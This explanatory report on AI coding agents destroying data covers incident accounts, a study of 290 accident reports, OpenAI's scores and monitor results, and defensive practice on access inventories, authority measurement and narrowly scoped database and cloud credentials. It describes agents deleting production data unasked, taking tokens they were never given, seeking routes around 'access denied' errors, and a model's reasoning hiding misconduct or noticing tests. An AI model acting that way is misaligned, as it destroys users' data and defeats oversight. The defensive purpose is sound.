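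Abdelwahab puts some of the responsibility on the agent. He argues that a person knows staging and production mean different things and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to carry on. But GitLab's engineer knew the difference between the two servers and still ran the command on the wrong one, and Claude Opus 5 stopped and reported the damage in the Supabase case. Abdelwahab's stronger point is that the agent at PocketOS chose a deletion nobody had requested, which neither GitLab's engineer nor Atlassian's script did.

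These explanations are compatible. PocketOS lost its data because the agent chose to delete a volume, the agent could reach a token, the token's scope covered production, and the API acted immediately. Changing any one of these conditions would have prevented or delayed the loss. PocketOS controlled where the token was, and Railway controlled which scopes were available and how soon the API deleted data. Cursor and Anthropic had the most influence over the agent's choice. Neither had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

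Amazon and the Swedish broadcaster TV4 both attribute their incidents to people. TV4 blames the loss of its season on "the human factor". Amazon says the engineer in the Kiro case had broader permissions than expected, so the outage was a problem of access settings, not AI. The losses at Kyoto University and Atlassian support this view, since excessive permissions made them possible without any agent. But excessive permissions do not explain why Kiro chose to delete a working environment, if the Financial Times is right that it did. TV4's explanation is vaguer, since "the human factor" could mean the person who gave the agent access, the person who should have been watching it, or the person responsible for backups.

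Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in how the Kiro outage is explained. A separate dispute gives some reason for caution about its account. After a series of outages on its shopping website and app in early 2026, Amazon said that only one had involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a staff meeting about the outages. This does not contradict Amazon's account of the Kiro outage, but outsiders cannot check that account.

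Madden, who works for Prisma, argues that "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." He says database software has long assumed that users know what they are doing, and that agents make the same mistakes as inexperienced people, only faster. When older versions of Prisma met a problem they could not handle, they suggested a command that wipes the database. His article promotes a new version without that command or the shadow database, so Prisma benefits from his diagnosis, but he is unusually frank for a supplier in faulting its earlier design. Madden concedes that no database tool can restrain an agent that has the production password and connects directly.

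Grigorev blames himself, writing that he "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have caught the deletion. Crane ended up closer to this view than his first article suggests. After the recovery, he told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day but had not understood the risks "because I thought we were protected".

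## Why agents delete things nobody asked them to delete

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper by Shawn Zhong and colleagues for the 2026 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, sorts 290 accident reports by cause. It finds faults in the models, in the harnesses and in the way users review commands, often in the same accident. Developers are training models to make fewer of these mistakes, and OpenAI has published scores for this since November 2025.

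### The 290 reports

Most of the reports, 205, are bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, with the most about Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

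The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated ways to attack) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). They first read 100 reports by hand to define labels for causes and effects. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and adjusted the definitions. The labels therefore rest on what users wrote about an accident, and small differences between the counts mean little.

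Agents overwrote data in 44% of the incidents and exploits, deleted it in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Some replaced working source code with placeholders, and others cut files to zero bytes. Both destroy the old contents without running a deletion command, so a rule that blocks `rm` would miss the largest group of cases.

In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the project folder to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Agents often have a good reason to work outside the project folder, because programs read their settings from the home directory and installers write to shared folders. One agent was trying to fix a missing header (a small file that a compiler needs) and removed all the compiling tools instead.

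Zhong and colleagues found a model failure in 168 of the 290 reports, a harness failure in 218 and a failure of user review in 105. The counts add up to more than 290 because many reports involve more than one kind of failure. For example, a model may propose a harmful command that the harness's filter doesn't recognise, when the user has switched off approval prompts.

Harness faults have the highest total partly because the cause counts include the 83 weaknesses. A reported gap in a command filter, for example, counts as a harness fault even if no one has lost a file. So the totals do not show that harness faults cause more losses than model errors do.

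The totals don't give a rate per session, because people don't report uneventful sessions. Striking cases are also more likely to become public. A user may well post about losing a whole drive, but probably not about losing a temporary file. In 83% of the reports that indicate when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately. Losses that people discover months later, or never, are less likely to be in such a collection.

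Comparisons between products and years have the same problem. Claude Code may have more reports than Codex because it has more users, or because its users complain in places the researchers searched. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* counts 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more error-prone, but wider use and longer tasks could produce the same increase even if each new model made fewer mistakes.

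### How the model fails

A wrong action by the model was a factor in 130 reports. In 76 of them, the model pursued a different goal from the user's. One agent deleted files it had been told to archive. Archiving and deleting both remove files from the folder, so a quick look there afterwards would not reveal the mistake.

In 50 reports the model understood the task but did more than it was asked to. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Because the agent runs under the user's account, the operating system records the same owner for its files and the user's. The agent has to work out from the conversation or the project's history which files it created.

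Incorrect tool use was a factor in 27 reports. In one, an agent trying to delete a file named `~` ran `rm -rf ~` and erased the user's home directory, because the shell treats a bare `~` as shorthand for that directory. The agent should have written `rm -rf ./~`, which refers to an item named `~` in the current folder.

In 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had mistakenly wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases while trying to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's path. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and said it occurred when users had given the model full access without a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. For example, an agent might point `$HOME` at a temporary folder for a test and later run `rm -rf "$HOME"` to clean up. If that command runs in a fresh shell, `$HOME` has its normal value again, and the command deletes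 the real home directory. Kyoto University lost its research files to a similar error.

In 56 reports, the model failed to follow the user's instructions. In 38 of these, it ignored an instruction it still had. One agent explained that it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. Like the PocketOS "confession", this is weak evidence of the real cause.

In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's input when it summarized a long session. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a better model alone cannot solve this, since it cannot obey a rule that is missing from its input. That is slightly too strong, because a better model could also write better summaries. But a user several hours into a session has no easy way to tell whether the model's input still includes "never touch the customer table".

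Instructions planted by an attacker contributed to the incidents in 21 reports. In the paper's examples, agents leaked secrets or gave the attacker lasting access to the machine. But attacks explain few of the model failures in this sample, and most came from ordinary requests by the agent's own user.

### OpenAI's test of destructive actions

Many of these failures look like lapses that a more careful model would avoid, and developers have since replaced many of the models involved, so the problem might fade as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes alignment (training a model to act as its developers and users intend) as "the primary lever" against unwanted behaviour.

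OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the task. After noticing this, the company began training them to avoid destroying data. Suppose Ana edits a file while her agent is rewriting the same part of the program. The agent finds code it did not write, takes it for an error and runs `git reset --hard`, which returns the tracked files to their last committed state and erases Ana's uncommitted edits.

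To train against this, OpenAI used a second model to play the user and make conflicting edits during practice tasks. It rewarded the coding model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI also built a test of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are probably the share of test runs that a model passes, although the system cards do not define them exactly.

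| Model | Score | Card with this score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 | April and July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
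| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 |

The December value comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the April values from its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the July values from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If the scores are pass rates, the failure rate fell from 34% with GPT-5-Codex to 10% with GPT-5.5, then rose to 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

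Training may not explain all of the improvement. The biggest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had also added an instruction to the Codex prompt to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The July card confirms that OpenAI tested earlier models with extra cautious prompting and GPT-5.6 without it. The drop to 0.83 may therefore mean that the prompt accounted for much of the earlier scores, that GPT-5.6 is less careful, or both. Testing the same model with and without the prompt would settle this, but the cards do not report such a test.

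An agent can also pass a test like this by changing little or nothing. OpenAI's July card therefore adds a stricter score for completing a difficult task correctly while leaving the user's data alone. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. Sol avoided overwriting data in 83% of runs, but it did that and completed the task correctly in fewer than half of all runs.

OpenAI ran a harder test in April 2026, in which an agent had to undo its own work after a long session without damaging the user's. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08, despite scoring 0.88 on the main test. OpenAI chose difficult sessions, so the scores do not predict how often users lose work. They do show that a model can handle unexpected edits well and still fail almost every time at cleaning up, a common request that involves deletion.

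### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6 Sol was not always safer than GPT-5.5. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI had both models continue the same internal coding sessions from the same point, while another model simulated the results of their commands. A monitoring model then graded their actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

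Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence, which also makes it more useful on long tasks, partly explains the difference. Both models tended to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it.

In one example from real use inside OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. After the user objected, Sol stopped and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. The user had authorised a deletion, so an instruction such as "delete nothing without permission" might not have helped.

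OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are much better. One set of tests used realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs and Astra in none. When OpenAI added its standard policy on when to ask users for confirmation, Sol's rate fell to zero. These tasks differ from the coding tests, so Astra's 0% is not comparable with the rates in the table.

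OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, about once in 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times, about once in 740. The flags cover all serious misbehaviour, including leaks and disabling security controls, so the rate for deletion alone must be the same or lower.

Some of this drop could come from the monitor missing more misconduct, because OpenAI judged the models' behaviour from their written reasoning, and it reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct. This is less of a concern for deletion, since OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise highly destructive actions from the commands alone. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such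 signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read messages. The deletion at PocketOS also began when an agent found a token that nobody had given it for the task. A model that destroys nothing in a test can therefore still be more likely to obtain access that would let it cause a large loss.

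OpenAI also tested how models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes. Astra's lower rate is a large improvement, but anyone who sets an access limit should still expect an agent to look for a way around it.

The figures in this comparison all come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra separately on simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The clearer rules greatly reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them. The exercises did not involve deletion, and Astra may have behaved differently because it often considered that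 it was in a simulation.

### Why a better model does not limit the damage

Even a very low error rate adds up over many commands. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model issues a seriously destructive command once in every 10,000 commands, each task takes 200 commands, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error is:

- in one task, 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%
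- in 100 tasks, 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%

If a new model made a tenth as many errors, the risk would fall to about 0.2% for one task and 18% for 100 tasks. But it would reach 86% again after 1,000 tasks, which a company with many programmers could complete quickly. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 tasks, the model could make no more than about one serious error in 20 million commands.

Such a rate would be very hard to confirm by testing. When a test of *n* commands produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of one failure in 20 million commands would therefore take around 60 million commands without a failure. After 500 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. OpenAI similarly warns that zero failures in a test does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

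Real errors probably cluster in unusual situations, though. A model might complete thousands of ordinary cleanups and then fail every time a folder contains a Windows junction to another disk. The calculation therefore overstates the risk for a user who never has such a folder and greatly understates it for someone whose whole project is built that way.

Nobody has shown that agents delete the wrong data more often than engineers do, so a supporter of the better-models view could reasonably object that engineers make mistakes too and still get production access. But an agent runs far more commands in a day than an engineer, and every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. GPT-5.6's misunderstanding of `$HOME` affected unrelated users, while an engineer's would affect only one employer. Companies also don't rely on their engineers' skill alone. Atlassian, for example, reduced the number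 of services that could delete data.

Some losses happen because the model lacks information. The command that emptied the Supabase database looked like a harmless comparison of two versions, and an agent building a program may run a destructive script hidden in somebody else's code. A more careful model would check more often, but it can't check everything without becoming too slow to be useful. When Zhong and colleagues showed agents which files each command had changed, the agents detected and undid hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job.

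Developers and users may also supervise a more reliable model less. OpenAI removed the extra cautious prompting from GPT-5.6 partly to let it work more independently, and the model's stricter score stayed at 0.44. A company that responds to a safer model by connecting it to more systems will have fewer accidents per task, but each accident could destroy more.

Training can make wrong deletions rarer, and the decline from 2.9% to zero in OpenAI's office tests suggests that the reduction can be large. Training can also make an agent more likely to stop when a system refuses a request. But a test score measures only how often a model goes wrong. The damage it could do depends on its access, and a model that scores 0.90 might be able to reach one folder of build files or every database in the company.

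Training is still the main protection for data that the agent must be allowed to delete. A credential valid only for machines 1, 2 and 3 would have stopped Sol from accessing the other three, but not from deleting the wrong files on machine 1.

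## Listing what an agent could destroy before giving it access

An access inventory is a list of everything an agent could delete or overwrite. The person responsible for the agent should write this list before the first session, working from the same account, machine and settings the agent will use.

The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said agents should not touch credentials, confidential company data or personal files, and some also ruled out production systems and anything outside the working directory. PocketOS never decided to let its agent delete production either, but a stray token made it possible. An inventory would have identified the token if its writer had checked the token's scope.

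*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius as everything it can affect without someone making a new authorization decision. A database that the agent can delete only after a colleague enters a separate password is therefore outside the blast radius.

### What to list

The list should start with the folders that the agent's account can change. On Linux and macOS, deleting a file normally requires write permission for its folder, not for the file itself, so marking a file read-only does not protect it from deletion. The list should also include every mounted drive, meaning any disk or network share that appears as a folder on the computer. Folders that synchronise with a cloud service should have their own line, because deleting a file there also deletes the cloud copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of an agent destroying a user's iCloud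 documents.

The next step is to look for links that lead out of the project. On Linux and macOS, `find . -type l` lists symbolic links, which are small files that point to another file or folder. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists links and junctions. The `rm` command deletes a symbolic link without touching the file it points to, but a program that writes to the link changes that file. If `prices.csv` in Ana's project is a link to her office's price list, a command ending in `> prices.csv` overwrites the office's list.

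The next step is to search for credentials. They are often stored in `.env` files, where programmers keep a project's passwords and keys, in settings folders in the home directory, and in environment variables, which are named values that programs normally pass on to any program they start. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found code that accesses stored credentials in 52 skills, which are add-ons that give an agent extra instructions and scripts. One skill it examined looks for an access token in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and, if there is none, takes it from an environment variable. A person should do this search, not the agent, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of its prompt. The list should also include programs that are already logged in, since an agent can use them without seeing the password.

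An inventory of what an agent could destroy lists the operations each credential allows. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists 15 permissions for office agents in a form that suits this step. Each permission matches a credential that a system can issue, and most tools have separate entries for reading and writing. The inventory also has to separate deletion from other kinds of writing, because a credential that can add records may or may not be able to delete them. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, it must also account for credentials that can create other credentials. If a token cannot delete a database but can create another token that can, it belongs on the list as a way to delete the database.

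An agent's credentials show which databases, servers and cloud storage it can reach. Each should have its own line in the list, marked as production or staging. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines held credentials for production databases, and two of the agents deleted production tables during ordinary debugging. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing, but no control would have stopped the agents from deleting a table of customer orders. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a security company and have not released the records, so outsiders cannot check the account.

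The last items on the list are the backups, with a note of whether any credential already listed can delete them, shorten their retention period, or delete something whose backups are deleted with it, as happened with the volume at PocketOS. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reserving the right to remove snapshots or change backup policy for a separate administrator, and not letting an agent obtain it through its usual requests for more access.

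### Three questions for each item

The list can record whether the agent could delete each item alone. In a security company's preprint, *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) count all the parts of a system under common control as one party. A second check adds nothing if the party it should restrain can change the check's rule, supply the expected answer, switch the check off or bypass it. An approval prompt therefore does not count as a second check if the agent can edit the settings file that controls prompts.

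It is sometimes easy to tell whether a task needs a particular right. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet add-on, which doesn't need an unrestricted shell. In harder cases, Salomon and colleagues suggest comparing each possible effect with the user's instructions, the work ticket and company policy. These may support the effect, contradict it or leave the answer unknown, in which case someone has to decide. Removing too many rights can also cause problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company's account of a year with agents, in which overly narrow permissions left the agents with an incomplete view of the system.

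An inventory of what an agent could destroy is more useful if it grades how recoverable each item is than if it gives a plain yes or no. The cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* fall into four such grades. Where the reports show whether users could recover, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, 17% ended in partial loss, and 23% ended in total loss.

Suppose Ana works for an invented company of six people that sells seeds online, and wants an agent on her laptop to repair the order page. Her inventory might look like this:

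| What the agent could destroy | Alone? | Needed for the task? | Could the loss be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code in `/home/ana/shop` | Yes | Yes | Committed work easily, the rest not at all |
| Ana's documents and photographs | Yes | No | Easily for 30 days, from the sync service |
| Office network drive | Yes | No | With effort, from last night's copy |
| Office price list, through a link in the project | Yes | Reading only | With effort, from last night's copy |
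| Staging database (password in `.env`) | Yes | Yes | Easily, with a script that rebuilds it |
| Production database (hosting token in Ana's home folder) | Yes | No | With effort, from the production backups |
| Production backups (same hosting token) | Yes | No | No |
| Code history on GitHub (Ana's login) | Unknown | Adding to it only | With effort, from colleagues' copies |
| Monthly database export on an unplugged disk | No | No | Easily, by exporting again |

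The same token can delete both the production database and its backups. If the agent deleted both, the company would have only the monthly export and could lose up to a month of orders. This is the most urgent problem, and it is easy to fix. The agent doesn't need the token to repair the order page, so Ana can remove the token from the laptop.

The agent has to be able to change the source code, so Ana should commit her work and send a copy to GitHub before each session.

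The GitHub entry is unknown because a rule on the site blocks everyone from rewriting the history, but Ana is an administrator and her login may be able to turn that rule off. Until somebody checks, she should assume an agent using her login could destroy the history.

### AuthorityLens: measuring outcomes instead of settings

It is hard to tell from a harness's settings whether an agent can do something alone, because mode names such as "Plan" and "Full Access" describe how the designers expect people to use each mode. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead measures which results each mode makes possible and who has to take part in producing them.

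The first step is a fixed list of 599 outcomes, called Agent-599, which includes deleted files, dropped database tables, changed passwords and sent messages. An outcome is a result, such as a particular file being gone while the files around it are unchanged, regardless of how the agent brings it about. The participants, or principals, are the agent, the user and sometimes a second model that reviews the agent's requests.

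A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of principals who can bring about an outcome together, but could not if any one of them left. If an agent can delete a file only with the user's approval, the coalition is the agent and the user. If the agent can also delete the file in another way that needs no approval, the agent alone is the coalition, even though the first method still shows the user a prompt.

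Chen and colleagues derive three measures from these coalitions. Let *N* be the number of outcomes on the list and *R* the number that at least one coalition can achieve.

- System Authority is the share of outcomes that the configuration makes possible: *R* / *N*.
- Authority Separation is the average number of principals that an achievable outcome requires: (sum of *m*(*x*) over the *R* achievable outcomes) / *R*, where *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*.
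- Principal Authority measures how much one principal *p* can bring about: (sum of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over all *N* outcomes) / *N*, where *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes *p*. An outcome adds 1 if *p* can achieve it alone, 1/2 if *p* needs one partner, and 0 if *p* belongs to no minimal coalition for it.

Codex's "Ask" mode, in which the user approves certain requests, makes 597 of the 599 outcomes possible. The agent can achieve 318 alone and needs the user for the other 279. The measures are therefore:

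- System Authority: 597/599 = 0.997
- Authority Separation: (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467
- the agent's Principal Authority: (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764
- the user's Principal Authority: (279/2)/599 = 0.233

Each Principal Authority score measures what one principal could do, not its share of a fixed total, so the two scores do not have to add up to 1. If the agent starts a helper agent with the same rights, both agents score 0.764. The helper could delete the same data and does not act as a check on the first agent.

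### Results for Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI

Chen and colleagues examined the source code of three harnesses and ran experiments in simulated environments. They covered 13 configurations, including four Gemini CLI modes that they tested with and without a reviewing model. The table leaves out the four versions with the reviewer.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Achievable by one principal | System Authority | Authority Separation |
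|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask and Auto | 597 | 318 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build and Plan | 537 | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 0.127 | 1.092 |

Turning on Full Access in Codex adds only two outcomes to those the agent can achieve, but it raises the share it can achieve without anyone else's approval from 53% to 100%.

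OpenCode and Gemini both have a Plan mode, but only Gemini's reduces what an agent can do. OpenCode's blocks the built-in editing tool but leaves the shell available, so all 537 outcomes possible in Build mode remain possible. Gemini's removes the shell, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76 and leaves no way to delete files. Gemini's version would be much safer for someone who wants an agent to look at a project without changing it.

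Adding the reviewing model to Gemini CLI does not change which outcomes are achievable, but nearly all of them then require one more principal. In Yolo mode, the number of outcomes the agent can achieve alone falls from 545 to 11.

Eight of the outcomes are forced deletions, five inside the project folder and three outside it. Codex and OpenCode both check certain deletion commands before running them, but the researchers found ways around both checks. In Codex's Ask and Auto modes, the sandbox still blocked deletions outside the project unless a reviewer approved them. OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell, so the agent could delete files outside the project without approval. An inventory should therefore not count a command check as protection unless there is also a limit on which files the agent can delete.

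Read-only access to files also did not prevent all data loss. In Codex's Auto mode, the reviewing model has this access, yet it could achieve 134 outcomes by itself. Most were reads, but in one it cancelled uncommitted changes in a database through a connection that was already open.

These scores give every outcome equal weight, so deleting one temporary file counts as much as dropping a database table. They also leave out how likely an agent is to do either, so they do not measure risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that users with other priorities could assign their own weights. In Ana's table, the agent can by itself cause seven of the nine losses, but losing the production backups would matter far more than losing the staging database.

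The method also counts every reviewer as a full participant, even one who approves everything without reading it. Wu and colleagues' stricter rule about common control might count an agent and its reviewing model as one participant if the same person can reconfigure both. The results apply only to particular versions of the three harnesses, and the researchers may have missed some routes. A missed route could make more outcomes possible or let fewer principals achieve them, so the true position can be worse than the System Authority and Authority Separation scores indicate, but not better.

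### Checking the list on disposable data

An inventory based only on settings can be wrong, so it needs testing. Chen and colleagues used synthetic data and credentials, and placed control objects beside each target to make sure that nothing else changed. A small company can do much the same:

1. Create test data in the same place as the real data, for instance a folder on the office drive with the files `target.txt` and `keep.txt`. A colleague should create it, so that it has the same owner and settings as the real data. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, the owner of a table can always delete it, so a table made by the agent's own account would reveal nothing about the others.
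2. Wait until the next backup has run.
3. Delete `target.txt` by its exact name, without wildcards or variables, from the agent's account and inside the same harness mode and sandbox. A person should issue the command. If the model is asked to do it and refuses, the refusal can look like an access limit when none exists.
4. If the deletion fails, try another route to the same test file, such as a short Python script.
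5. Check from a different account that `target.txt` is gone or still there, and that `keep.txt` is unchanged. An error message is not enough evidence, and neither is its absence.
6. Restore `target.txt` from the backup and note how long it takes.

For a cloud service, the test data can be a small database in a separate test project. After the provider has backed it up, the tester deletes it with the credential from the agent's machine and checks whether the backup still exists. At PocketOS, this test would have shown the token's real scope and the weakness of the backups.

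Testing a limit by trying to delete real data is unsafe because the system may allow the deletion. If there is no safe way to create a test object, the credential's documented permissions are the next best evidence, and any doubtful entry should stay at "yes". A failed test deletion rules out only the routes that the tester tried.

### When to repeat the inventory

An inventory goes out of date when someone adds a credential, mounts a drive, installs an add-on, changes the approval mode or moves a database. A harness update can also change which routes the agent can use. Each of these changes is a reason to recheck the affected entries, as is any surprising deletion, even a harmless one. Salomon and colleagues argue that if a company only closes the alert after such a deletion, the same access stays in place for the next task.

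They propose keeping a record for each dangerous combination of access and missing checks. It lists the affected agents and credentials, the person responsible, the change required and the date of the last check. The company either retests every affected machine before closing the record or accepts the risk until a set review date. For the three developers with production credentials, the company would have to confirm on each machine that the database blocks the deletion of production tables or requires separate approval.

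A small company can do this by adding an owner and a "last checked" date to each row of its table. It should also schedule regular full reviews, because nobody may notice when a colleague saves a powerful token in a home folder.

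## Limiting credentials to the task

Once an inventory shows what an agent could destroy, the agent's owner can remove the rights that the task doesn't need. For databases and cloud services, this mostly means issuing new credentials. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a common practice that does the opposite, in which companies give an agent the same fixed credentials as an employee, covering everything the job might require.

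### Choosing what a credential allows

The agent should have its own account on each service, separate from its user's. A new account normally starts with few rights or none, so someone has to grant each additional one. The service's logs then show which deletions came from the agent. If something goes wrong, the user can disable the agent's account and keep working in their own.

Staging and production need separate credentials. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, but the token it had found was valid for both. If an agent's credential works only in staging, a mistaken attempt to delete production data fails with an error.

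An agent's access to production should be read-only unless the task requires a change there. The agent can often find the cause of a fault by reading logs and records, then test the repair in staging. Even with read-only access, it may leak customer records or find a stored password that lets it do more.

When the agent does have to change something, its credential should specify both the operations and the resources, for example adding rows to one table. A general right to "write" is often too broad. Qovery (2026), which sells software for running applications in the cloud, points out that a token meant for modifying an environment can often delete it as well. It recommends, and sells, a token whose permissions the customer defines action by action.

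Credentials should expire quickly, too. A token that lasts an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file a month later. But expiry offers no protection during that hour, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Many services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can exchange for new short-lived tokens. An agent that can read the refresh token can keep renewing its access.

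Long-lived tokens therefore belong where the agent can't read them. One method is to give the token to a small separate program that runs under another account and accepts only a few kinds of request. Ana's agent could send this program a request to point `test.example.com` at a new server, and the program would contact the hosting company using its own token. The program is a deputy in Hardy's sense, so it has to check each request rather than forward whatever the agent sends.

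### A database role that can read production and change staging

Suppose Ana's seed company keeps two PostgreSQL databases, `shop_production` and `shop_staging`, on one server. Her agent needs to look at real orders to find a fault, but should change only the staging copy. An administrator can create a role, PostgreSQL's term for an account, with these commands:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN PASSWORD 'a-long-random-password'
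  VALID UNTIL '2026-10-31';

-- while connected to shop_production
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;

-- while connected to shop_staging
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE
  ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON ALL SEQUENCES IN SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;
```

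A schema is a named group of tables, and `public` is the usual one. `SELECT` is the right to read. The last line lets the role use the counters that number new rows. The password stops working for new connections at the start of 31 October, though PostgreSQL doesn't close connections that are already open.

If the agent runs `DELETE FROM orders;` in staging, the rows disappear. In production the same command returns:

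`ERROR:  permission denied for table orders`

An attempt to remove the whole table with `DROP TABLE orders;` fails with a different message, because PostgreSQL reserves that right for the table's owner:

`ERROR:  must be owner of table orders`

This role would also have prevented the accident in which Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the address of a production database. Prisma would have connected as `shop_agent`, tried to wipe the tables and received an error.

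One password is enough here because PostgreSQL keeps separate table permissions for each database. If production runs on its own server, the administrator creates a role with a different password on each server.

The role has some gaps to check:

- `ON ALL TABLES` covers only the tables that exist when the administrator runs the command. The agent can't read a table that someone adds later, which is inconvenient but safe.
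- If the agent has to change the structure of staging tables, it must own them. An administrator who solves this by making the agent the owner in both databases has removed the protection.
- A database function can run with its owner's rights, and PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function unless someone withdraws that right. If the company has such a function for clearing out old orders, say `purge_old_orders()`, the agent can delete production data with `SELECT purge_old_orders();`, although it has no right to delete a single row.
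- PostgreSQL also has a setting, `default_transaction_read_only`, that makes sessions read-only. It is no substitute for narrow grants, because the agent can switch it off with one command.

### A cloud token that can edit domains but not delete volumes

PocketOS created its token to add and remove web domains. On Amazon Web Services, an administrator could limit a credential to roughly that job with this policy:

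```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "route53:ListResourceRecordSets",
      "route53:ChangeResourceRecordSets"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:route53:::hostedzone/Z0EXAMPLE"
  }]
}
```

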